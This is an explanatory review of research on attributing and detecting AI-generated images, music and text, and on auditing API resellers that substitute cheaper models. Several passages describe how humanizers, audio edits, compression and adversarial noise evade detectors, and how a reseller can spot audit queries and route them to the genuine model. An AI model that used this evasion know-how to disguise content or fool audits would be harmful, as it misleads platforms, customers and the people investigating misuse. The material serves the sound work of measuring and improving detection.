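| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 41% |
| SDXL Juggernaut | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

The makers of SDXL Juggernaut fine-tuned it from the published weights of SDXL, which is how hobbyists and small companies produce most of the models on sharing sites. Fine-tuning changes what a model tends to draw, but it often doesn't change the decoder, which produces much of the trace. Images from the variant therefore have nearly the same texture as images from related models. If one of those models is on the classifier's list, the classifier attributes the image to it with high confidence. The threshold does not help, because it only catches images unlike those from any listed model.

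Midjourney 6 failed in a similar way, since Midjourney 7 was among the known models. That error might not matter to an investigator who wants to know which company to contact. The errors on DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 are more worrying, because the system confidently assigned most of their images to other generators, with no obvious closely related model to explain it. An outsider using this threshold would have attributed 97% of DALL·E 3's images to the wrong model.

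When the researchers grouped images from withheld generators by similarity, without any labels, DALL·E 3's images formed a clean cluster, so the trace itself may not have been the problem. Across the five divisions, this procedure sorted images from the ten withheld generators into five to nine groups, most of which came almost entirely from one source. Someone with many suspicious images could therefore notice that they share an unfamiliar origin, even if a verdict on any single image would be wrong.

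### Keeping the list up to date

New generators appear constantly, so several groups have tried to avoid training a new classifier for each one. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small database with a few labelled images from each generator. The system finds the images most similar to the disputed one and uses their labels to identify which generator made it.

The system first discards most of the picture's content so that its subject doesn't dominate the comparison. A computer stores the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The system keeps only whether that number is divisible by 8, so 200 becomes black and 203 becomes white. The result looks like noise, and its pattern differs between generators.

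An examiner can add a generator by adding a few examples, and can show a sceptic the images behind a match, but the accuracy is much lower. On GenImage, an older benchmark with eight generators and real photographs, the system was right 54.0% of the time with ten examples of each. On WildFake, another collection, it was right 62.3% of the time. Accuracy on GenImage rose to 88.7% when the system only had to distinguish broad groups, such as diffusion models and GANs, but knowing the group doesn't identify which company's model made an image. The frozen network from Raw-Patch Attribution, with a new final layer fitted to ten images per generator, reached about 72% under the same GenImage protocol.

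Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, tested how accurately a system could use ten examples to identify image generators that were absent from its training. It was right 75.3% of the time when choosing among five such generators and 53.5% among 15. Guessing would give 20% and about 7%, so the examples clearly help, but accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. The researchers deliberately left fine-tuned variants out of their collection of 45 generators, but an outsider tracing images in practice cannot exclude them.

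Incremental learning instead adds generators to one classifier over time. *IncreFA* (Qin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduced generators four at a time without reusing the old training images. The system kept a compressed record of 150 examples per source and organised its internal representation by model family. Its accuracy fell from 99.99% at the start, when it only had to separate one generator from real images, to 78.80% at the end. A classifier without these measures fell to 35.24%.

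Training the same system on everything at once gave 95.93%, about 17 points more than training it in sequence. Many third parties can avoid that loss, because a few hundred images per generator take up little space. A newsroom or university can keep the images and retrain on all of them at once.

The same system recognised 98.93% of images from unseen generators as unknown. This figure is far higher than the results for Raw-Patch Attribution, but the test withheld only two generators, Imagen 3 and Nano Banana, both from Google, and none of the known models were from Google. The test therefore did not cover the hard case of an unseen model closely related to a known one.

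Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, ask a narrower question: whether DALL·E 3 made an image. This suits a complaint against one company, since the examiner does not have to identify every other possible source. They began with 200 labelled images from DALL·E 3 and 67 from each of three other generators. They then added unlabelled images, which anyone can gather from the internet, and trained the classifier to treat them all as "not DALL·E 3". Some of these were from DALL·E 3, so they limited how much the classifier's performance on the labelled images could worsen.

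On the three hardest competitors (Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and SDXL), average precision rose from 0.903 to 0.928. This measure summarises precision across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The gain is small, and the unlabelled collection included images from all three generators, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a newly released model.

Even a developer has trouble identifying images made by its own model. Thieu and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its DALL·E 3 classifier wrongly flagged about 5–10% of images from other companies' models. If 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images came from DALL·E 3 and the classifier found them all, a 5% error rate would mean it also flagged about 48 of the other 950, so almost half of its flags would be wrong. A flag can justify asking OpenAI whether its model made an image, but it isn't enough to conclude that it did.

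### Telling language models apart

Language models write distinctively enough that a classifier can usually tell them apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% expected by chance. Shuffling the words in the answers barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal is in which words a model uses rather than their order. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so some of the signal is in the content.

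Close relatives were again harder to separate. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, with guessing at 25%.

These tests used the same model versions in training and testing. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, examined what happens when the developer updates the model. They trained their system, ATLAS, on the oldest of four versions from each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and tested it on short passages of roughly 90 to 220 words. The task was to name the family:

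| Test passages | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar versions and kinds of text | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New kinds of text | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both new | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Most earlier methods learn to predict the model family directly. ATLAS adapts a separate copy of a language model to each family's writing, then checks word by word which copy assigns the text the highest probability. If the Claude copy gives a word a probability of 0.02 and the GPT copy gives it 0.04, Claude scores 0.5 in that comparison and GPT scores 1. No word can count for more than 1, so a single odd phrase cannot decide the result. This approach reduced the accuracy lost when models are updated, but it still assigned about one passage in four to the wrong family in the hardest test. A classifier that an outsider trains once and never retrains will probably become less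 accurate.

Identifying which model wrote a text remains difficult even when the text is long. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assembled books averaging 49,000 words from ten leading language models and found that existing attribution methods performed up to 70% worse on models absent from their training data.

A newer approach needs no special classifier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading general-purpose models to name the laboratory behind a single text, without giving them a list of candidates or any sample texts. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Such a model can also list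 the features that led to its answer, which gives a person something to check. But an outsider who relies on it is using one developer's product to judge other developers, and sometimes to judge the developer that made it.

For the other eight laboratories, accuracy was at most 35%. The models usually attributed text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and text from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, as a possible reason. Sun and colleagues found that a model can inherit many stylistic habits this way, and ATLAS correctly identified the teacher of every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tested.

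This inheritance is useful for investigating whether a company copied a competitor, but it could mislead someone investigating a harmful text by pointing to Anthropic when the text came from a model that Anthropic neither built nor controls.

### Services that may not run the model they name

Many customers use a language model through a reseller, which forwards their requests to a developer's system. The reseller can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that this substitution also undermines research, because scientists who test a model through a third party may publish results about a different one.

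An outsider has more to work with when testing a service than when examining a stray text, because anyone can ask the service as many questions as they can afford. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for questions at the edge of what a model can answer. Most large models agree on common facts, while a model's answers about very obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. Between these are questions that a model answers consistently but differently from its competitors. For example, a model might always give the height of a minor hill as 1,412 metres when it is really 1,387. That mistake helps identify the model because other models are unlikely to repeat it.

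The auditor records the official model's answers to a few hundred such questions. Asking them again shows how often the official model departs from its own record, and from this the auditor calculates p₀, a cautious upper limit on that rate. If a reseller's answers differ from the record in k of n cases, the auditor calculates

P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

This is the probability that the genuine model would produce at least k differences if its true rate were p₀. The auditor flags the reseller if this probability is below 5%.

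Fang and colleagues used 224 questions to test Claude Sonnet 4.6. The official service's answers differed from its record on 1.3% of them. The upper limit is roughly 4.4%, or about ten answers. One reseller differed on 13.4%, about 30 answers, and the test flagged it. Another differed on 5.4%, about 12 answers, which chance could explain.

In controlled tests on 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a cheaper price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services or in 28 later checks that included newer models. These 44 results are encouraging, but the true false alarm rate could still be 6 or 7%. Once the auditor had prepared the questions, an audit of even the expensive GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, so ordinary customers could afford to run one regularly.

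Outsiders have used tests like these on real services. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 offerings on six resale platforms, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models. On seven platforms that offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. This difference is consistent with deliberate substitution but does not prove it. The method compares the behaviour of whole services, and the researchers say that finding the cause of a mismatch requires further independent evidence.

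*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also identified likely substitutes. It compared answers from 24 unofficial services with a reference database to check whether each service was running the model it advertised, and 11 failed. Two services selling "GPT-5" produced answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, both Chinese models, and answers from one selling "GPT-4o-mini" tended to resemble those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison is better evidence that a service isn't running the advertised model than that it is running a particular substitute, since the real substitute may be missing from the database.

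The choice of test also matters. LLMmap, another method that compares answers to fixed questions with those of known models, wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine services in trials by Fang and colleagues. An admission by the reseller, its routing records or its bills from the company that actually supplied the answers would be much firmer confirmation.

A dishonest reseller can also try to recognise the audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if test questions follow an unusual pattern, the reseller can send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Auditors therefore need ordinary-looking questions that they can replace often. Mixing the two models also makes detection harder. With two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues could reliably detect a cheap substitute once its share of requests reached a threshold, which ranged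 from 15% to 34% depending on the pair of models.

### What "model X made this" can mean

A trace in an image often cannot identify one program run by one company. Livne and colleagues describe a field in which at most a few hundred base models have led to hundreds of thousands of modified versions on open sharing sites. Some models from different developers also share components. HiDream reuses Flux's autoencoder, and when the researchers arranged generators by the similarity of their traces, HiDream landed among the Flux models. So an image with a Flux-like trace could come from Flux itself, from someone else's modification of it, or from another developer's model with the same decoder. The trace can support attributing the image to "a model of the Flux family, or one that shares its decoder", but attributing it to "Flux.1 Dev" usually requires more evidence.

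Commercial models raise the opposite problem because many apps may use the same one. If the apps differ only in their settings, an examiner will find few differences between their outputs. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish texts that one model had produced with different word-selection methods. Their accuracy on any pair of methods was at most 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Attribution may then correctly identify the model's developer without revealing which app delivered the output or which user requested it.

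These ambiguities affect whom an outsider can hold responsible. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, a well-supported attribution gives the outsider reason to seek an explanation from the developer, although an app built on the model may have removed a warning or added its own instructions. If the model is open-weight, its developer may have had no part in producing the item. For text, the outsider may have to name a broader set of possible sources, such as "Claude, or a model trained on Claude's outputs".

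## What is left of the trace after editing?

Few files reach an examiner as a model produced them. Streaming services compress songs, messaging apps shrink pictures, and students ask chatbots to reword essays. Most of this handling is innocent, though some people edit content to hide where it came from. Whether a detector still works after editing depends on which trace it uses. For example, a modest change of pitch can hide an AI-generated song from one detector but have almost no effect on another.

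### Small changes to a song

In January 2025, Afchar and colleagues tested their neural network for detecting AI music on tracks with edits that any user might make. It had reached 99.8% accuracy on unedited tracks, and they had not trained it on edited ones. The table shows its accuracy overall, on tracks passed through the decoder Encodec at its highest quality setting, and on real tracks. The compression tests used a low rate of 64 kilobits per second.

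| Edit | Overall | Encodec versions | Real tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Equalisation | 97.6% | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| Time stretching | 88.6% | 72.5% | 99.4% |
| MP3 compression | 73.8% | 7.0% | 99.3% |
| Added noise | 66.6% | 23.0% | 99.9% |
| Pitch shift of up to two semitones | 66.6% | 1.2% | 99.4% |
| Opus compression | 64.6% | 15.3% | 99.5% |
| AAC compression | 58.4% | 0.8% | 99.7% |

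The detector's overall accuracy was 58.4%, close to chance, because it labelled most of the compressed AI tracks as real. It hardly ever mislabelled a real track, so few musicians would be falsely accused of using AI. As with unfamiliar decoders, the detector apparently classified a track as human whenever it could not find the artifacts it had learned to detect.

Training the network further on edited tracks reliably restored its accuracy. But the researchers warn that there will always be an edit nobody anticipated.

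### Following the peaks when they move

People often change a song's speed for reasons unrelated to detection. Nightcore, for example, is a genre of sped-up songs, and TikTok users adjust music to fit their videos. But playing a recording faster multiplies all its frequencies by the same factor, so a detector that checks for the decoder's peaks at fixed frequencies fails. Dugelay and colleagues published a solution in July 2026.

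Suppose someone plays a song 1.25 times as fast. A peak at 4 kHz moves to 5 kHz, and a peak at 8 kHz moves to 10 kHz. On an ordinary frequency axis the first has moved by 1 kHz and the second by 2 kHz, so the pattern has stretched. On a logarithmic axis, every octave (a doubling of frequency) takes up the same space, and both peaks move by the same distance:

log₂(1.25f) = log₂ f + log₂ 1.25 ≈ log₂ f + 0.32

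Every peak moves up by 0.32 octave and the pattern keeps its shape, so the detector only has to look for it in different positions:

1. Average the spectrum over time, as the earlier Deezer detector does, and redraw it on a logarithmic axis with 1,920 steps per octave. Speeding a song up by 1.25 moves the pattern by about 618 steps.
2. Subtract a baseline so that only the peaks remain.
3. Slide a learned template w along the result x, and calculate how well it fits at each shift k: z_k = Σ w_i x_(i+k).
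4. Take the highest of these scores, add a learned constant, and convert the total into a probability with the same logistic formula as the earlier detector.

The best-fitting shift also shows how much someone changed the speed. For Suno v5, the estimated speed factor was off by 0.0004 on average. An examiner can therefore report the change along with the verdict, and anyone can undo it and check.

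The researchers trained the detector on 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 human songs, and compared it with their own version of the earlier detector. The altered songs played at 0.7 to 1.4 times their original speed. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate and is low if either is low.

| Training songs | Test songs | Earlier detector | New detector |
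|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 1.000 / 0.998 | 1.000 / 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.745 / 0.008 | 0.986 / 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Unaltered | 0.946 / 0.885 | 0.999 / 0.993 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.817 / 0.675 | 0.997 / 0.986 |

The earlier detector caught almost no altered songs unless it was trained on them. That training made it worse at recognising unaltered songs, because it had to look for peaks in many places at once. The new detector avoids this trade-off.

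Pitch shifting is harder to handle because it changes the pitch but keeps the song the same length. Software usually does this by stretching the song in time and then resampling it. The resampling moves the peaks, which the search can correct, but the stretching also weakens them. These are the new detector's results after training on speed-changed songs:

| Generator | Speed changed | Pitch shifted |
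|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | 0.999 / 0.983 | 0.920 / 0.439 |
| Suno v5 | 0.997 / 0.986 | 0.963 / 0.279 |
| Udio | 0.964 / 0.855 | 0.811 / 0.707 |

For Suno v5, the F1 score of 0.279 and precision of 0.987 imply that the detector caught only about 16% of the pitch-shifted AI songs. The high AUROC means that most of these songs still scored higher than human ones, so a lower threshold would catch many more. But a streaming service does not know which songs are pitch-shifted, so it would have to apply the lower threshold to every upload and would probably flag more human songs.

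Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalisation or file compression. The detector also needs retraining for each new generator, although this takes less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

### A wider test of music detectors

*MUSEBENCH*, published in October 2026, is a much broader test. It contains 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators, and compares 11 detectors, two of them commercial. The table shows the percentage of AI tracks that each of five detectors missed. Deezer's detector is the simple one based on spectral peaks, retrained on the benchmark's data. ResNet18 and AST are neural networks that analyse spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI are the commercial services.

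| Edit | Deezer | ResNet18 | AST | Ircam Amplify | Resemble AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| MP3 | 12.3 | 0.9 | 24.9 | 63.6 | 27.7 |
| OGG | 9.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 54.3 | 37.4 |
| AAC | 7.7 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Equalisation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| Loudness adjustment | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 28.8 |
| Pitch and speed change | 93.6 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 42.1 | 29.8 |
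| Added noise | 19.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 32.1 |

Detectors differ in which edits they tolerate. AST had little trouble with changes of pitch and speed but missed a quarter of the MP3s. Deezer's detector had only minor problems with MP3 compression but failed badly when pitch and speed were changed. Compression did less damage than in the 2025 study, perhaps partly because the MP3 and AAC files had twice the bitrate. A service could run two detectors with different weaknesses, but it would then have to deal with the false positives of both.

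The benchmark also tested detectors on generators left out of their training, one at a time. Deezer's detector still caught at least 98% of songs from Suno and from MAGNeT, an open model, but missed 61.3% from Udio and more than 90% from Riffusion, Stable Audio Open and Google's Lyria RealTime. *MUSEBENCH* suggests that detectors did well on some omitted generators because several generators were trained on the same music. For Deezer's detector, a shared decoder design is more likely the reason, since retraining a decoder on different music does not move its peaks. ResNet18 missed less than 1% of songs from each omitted generator, and AST missed at most 7.4%.

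AST and ResNet18 look far better than Deezer's detector until they are tested on unfamiliar human music. Of 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before any of the ten generators existed, Deezer's detector wrongly flagged 5.6%, AST 20.2% and ResNet18 71.6%. ResNet18 had flagged almost no human tracks from the same sources as its training data, so it may have learned to recognise those sources rather than human music in general.

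This result also casts doubt on ResNet18's success with edited songs. *MUSEBENCH* edited only AI-generated tracks, so a detector that labels most unfamiliar audio as AI would do well on this test even if the edits had destroyed every trace. Measuring how often detectors flag human songs after the same edits would show whether they respond to a remaining trace or to unfamiliar audio in general.

*MUSEBENCH* also includes songs made by people and AI together, which are human recordings remixed by a generator. The remixes follow suggestions from 31 professional musicians or extend those suggestions to similar tracks. ResNet18 missed none of the remixes and AST missed 4.8%, while Deezer's detector missed 36.8% and Ircam Amplify missed 39.6%. Every remix had passed through the generator in full, so these results do not measure how well detectors would handle a person singing over an AI backing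 track.

### Compressed and resized pictures

JPEG compression discards fine detail that viewers hardly notice, and many image detectors depend on that detail. *DailyBench* (2026), a test on recent image generators, gives this as the likely reason compression makes detectors less accurate. *TextRich* (2026) tested its best detector on images containing text from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, such as posters and app screenshots. Of three common kinds of degradation, JPEG compression reduced the detector's performance the most.

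The size of the effect varies greatly between detectors. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on 20 collections of generated images, without retraining the detectors for the edits. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on AI images. A JPEG quality of 100 is the lightest compression.

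| Detector | JPEG 100 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 30 | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 92.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

GAPL and CuRe are almost equally accurate on lightly compressed images, but under heavy compression GAPL loses 17 points and CuRe only two. CuRe is the paper's own method, so an independent test would be valuable. The detector in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* is also robust. Its score fell only from 98.6% to 96.2% when the JPEG quality dropped to 60, and was 97.3% on images at half size.

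Accuracy after compression also depends on the generator. In *DailyBench*, at a JPEG quality of 50, the detector FPD was 81.7% accurate for FLUX.2 but 73.8% accurate for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A newsroom therefore needs to know how a detector performs on compressed images from the generators it expects to encounter.

Cropping does less damage when the trace covers the whole picture, and Livne and colleagues' classifier could often identify the generator from a single small square. A screenshot can do more damage because it may resize the picture and then compress it again. CuRe's tests changed only one factor at a time, so they do not show the effect of several rounds of sharing.

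File formats can also distort these tests. The real images in the GenImage benchmark are JPEGs, so a detector may partly be detecting the file format. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector appeared to improve when the images were heavily compressed. Saving all the images at the same JPEG quality beforehand halved the apparent improvement, and images from one old generator accounted for nearly all of the rest.

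### Reworded text

Text detectors examine word choice, which rewording changes. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the balanced accuracy of trained detectors by about 12 to 13 points. Shortening a text can weaken detection more. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), cutting texts to 50 words reduced the share of AI texts that the open detector Fast-DetectGPT caught from 72% to 32%, at a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. The same cut barely affected Binoculars, another open detector.

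Shill and Nandi also applied every edit to human texts, a check that *MUSEBENCH* lacks. They tested nine detectors on two collections of text. In 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit, the AUROC rose when they edited only the AI texts, as if editing had made AI texts easier to detect. None of these was still a significant improvement once they edited the human texts too, so the detectors had partly been recognising the edit.

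A single score can mislead when texts have been paraphrased. One pass through an automatic paraphraser raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.854 to 0.935, apparently because the paraphraser left detectable patterns of its own. But at the threshold that flags 1% of unedited human texts, Binoculars caught 68% of the paraphrased AI texts, down from 74% of the originals. All nine detectors caught fewer AI texts after paraphrasing, and three caught less than half as many as before. The texts came from older language models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

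Invisible formatting characters did far more harm to human writers, making one detector flag 98% of the human texts in one collection and all of them in the other. Removing these characters before scoring restored 97% of the documents exactly and brought that detector's false positive rate back to 1%. Cleaning cannot undo changes to the words themselves, because the edited text contains no record of the original words.

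### Deliberate disguise

Detectors have more trouble when someone is trying to avoid them. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. When AI models wrote the passages from a simple request, the three detectors together missed AI text in only three of 891 verdicts. When the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter or more of them.

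Companies also sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Results for these tools have changed quickly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only detector tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder, the same study found that GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable to humanizers.

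By August 2026, Pangram was vulnerable too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts rewritten by a language model, before and after the rewrites went through one commercial humanizer. Before humanizing, Pangram missed 14–19% of the rewrites and GPTZero missed 38–44%. Afterwards, both missed at least 96%.

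*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 humanizers in October. Seven commercial detectors gave the most successful one's output an average 96% probability of being human. The least successful, which scored 13%, came from the company whose tool had defeated both detectors in the August study. The detectors may have become better at identifying its output, or the tool may work better on scientific abstracts than on the blog posts, emails and essays in the later test. Either way, a detector's score against humanizers can become outdated within months.

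Disguising AI-generated text can also damage it. Each of the 11 humanizers changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrases, but ten of the tools still altered a number or name in at least 20% of the documents that contained one. An editor may notice a wrong name even without being able to tell that a model wrote the article.

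Detectors that catch more humanized text also tend to flag more human writing by mistake. Pangram says it has internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it does not release them because they produce more of these false positives. Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, who had produced a text. Jev separated human originals from humanized rewrites with an AUROC of 0.864, while four specialised detectors scored at most 0.69. But at the ordinary cut-off of 50%, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

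People who openly use AI to polish their own work can look guilty. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts after a model had improved the prose, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. An institution that punished every flag would therefore catch more authors who had their own abstracts polished than people who had disguised AI-generated text.

Model fingerprints in images are also vulnerable to deliberate attack. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) tested 14 fingerprinting methods on 12 image generators. Attackers with full access to the method often removed the trace more than 80% of the time, and those without access more than 50%. Making an image appear to come from the wrong model was harder, but it was possible for half of the generators, according to the University of Edinburgh, where both researchers work.

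### Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

Existing detectors may fail because they are badly designed, or because the edited text really contains too little evidence. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved the limit on AUROC that applies to every detector. The distance in it, earlier called d, is the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text:

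TV = max over E of |P_AI(E) − P_human(E)|

Here E is any set of texts, and P_AI(E) and P_human(E) are the probabilities that an AI text and a human text belong to E. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all choices of E.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its true positive rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the bound on the AUROC:

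AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human texts only if TV is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text falls as models improve, because better models imitate human writing more closely. They found this trend in small experimental models and in versions of GPT-2, but they acknowledge that TV is extremely hard to measure for real text.

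Later evidence suggests that progress in AI does not by itself bring TV close to zero. TV is at least as large as any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that models had written from a simple request and flagged none of the 495 human passages, so TV between those two kinds of text was close to 1. The models were far more capable than GPT-2, but their developers had trained them to be helpful assistants, not to write like a random person. For the passages imitating particular authors, the same calculation gives a TV of about 0.9 or more.

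A detector's failure is weaker evidence about total variation distance (TV) than its success is. When Pangram misses 96% of humanized texts, TV may be small, or a better detector may be possible.

### Many samples from one source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out that the bound applies to a single sample, whereas an investigator often has many. Someone who suspects that a bot runs a social media account can examine hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between collections of human posts and collections of AI posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, however small it is for one post. More samples help unless the two distributions are identical.

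Suppose a test flags 50% of human posts and 60% of AI posts. It is almost useless for a single post. In 100 posts, however, it should flag about 50 if a person wrote them and 60 if a model did, and a dividing line at 55 gives the right answer roughly five times in six. With 400 posts the expected numbers are 200 and 240, and a line at 220 is right about 98% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of A is of the order of

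n ≈ (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. Fewer can be enough if the detector almost never flags human work. For example, a detector might catch 4% of disguised AI texts and wrongly flag one human text in 10,000. It would have a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 100 disguised texts, and a 1% chance of flagging at least one of 100 human texts.

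A longer sample can help in a similar way. When *MUSEBENCH* gave detectors 30 seconds of each track instead of 10, the false positive rate of one of them, RawNet2, fell from 31.6% to 10.7%.

This reply is most useful to platforms, which can see everything an account has uploaded. It is little help to a teacher with one essay or a fact-checker with one picture. The samples may also share a weakness, because if a humanizer gets one of a writer's texts past a detector, it may get all the others past it for the same reason. The conclusion also applies only to the account as a whole. An artist who mixes human and AI songs could have a suspicious catalogue, but that would not establish which songs came from a model.

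### Should a detector be public?

If a detector's developer publishes its code, researchers can measure its errors and a musician can see why it flagged a song. Afchar and colleagues criticise companies that sell detectors without publishing the code or any research on them, because outsiders cannot check their claims. They mention students who struggled to prove their innocence after a supposedly trustworthy tool flagged their work. But someone who wants to evade a public detector can also study it and privately test an edited file before releasing it.

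*MUSEBENCH* gives some idea of how much it helps an attacker to know the detector. It tested AI songs with faint noise added to fool two particular detectors. Those two missed about 90% of the songs, while five neural networks that analyse spectrograms missed only 9–12%. But Ircam Amplify missed 79%, compared with 46% after ordinary noise, even though its design is not public.

Yao and Juarez (2026), in *SPRINT*, propose publishing the method and keeping only a key secret. The key determines a set of pixel positions. For each generator, the examiner trains a network to predict the values of those pixels, then attributes a disputed image to the generator whose network makes the smallest errors. An attacker without the key does not know which pixels the networks predict.

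On images of faces from 12 generators, the system was right 99.17% of the time, and attempts to remove or forge the trace succeeded at most about 1% of the time. It was almost as accurate, at 98.83%, on six closely related versions of one generator. It needs only images from each generator, so a third party can build it without the developer's help.

Outsiders can still measure the error rates of a detector that uses a secret key by submitting images whose origin they know and counting the mistakes. But they cannot reproduce a particular verdict without the key, which matters most to someone wrongly accused because of that verdict. An independent expert could examine the case with the key, but everyone else would have to trust that expert. A leaked key would also make the system vulnerable again.

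Yao and Juarez also assumed that attackers could not submit images to the detector and learn from the results. This does not hold for a service that anyone can use, such as Deezer's free checker, because a user can keep editing a file until the result changes. Limiting the number of checks would make this harder, but it would also restrict the journalists and researchers who need to run many files through a detector to find out how often it is wrong.

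## How well do crowds recognise AI-generated content?

People can also judge content without a detector, individually or by vote. Wikipedia editors, forum members and the volunteers who write notes on X do something like this. A vote can be much more accurate than one person's judgement, or less accurate, depending on how good the judges are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of voting

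Suppose five people each decide whether a person or a model wrote an article. Each is right with probability p, and nobody's mistakes depend on anyone else's. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has the probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table also gives the result for a vote of 101 people:

| One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | almost 100% |
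| 55% | 59.3% | 84% |
| 45% | 40.7% | 16% |

Voting makes good judges better, but judges who are usually wrong do even worse as a group.

The formula assumes that judges make errors independently, which is false when they share a misconception. Suppose one article in ten is a human text full of words that readers associate with chatbots. Each judge correctly classifies only 10% of these articles and 99% of the rest, or about 90% overall. A majority vote of five judges is almost always right about the ordinary articles and almost always wrong about the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is about 90%, the same as a single judge's.

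### Readers who use chatbots every day

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge whether a person or AI wrote each of 300 short articles, presented in five rounds. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers had to explain every answer, and the researchers never told them which answers were wrong.

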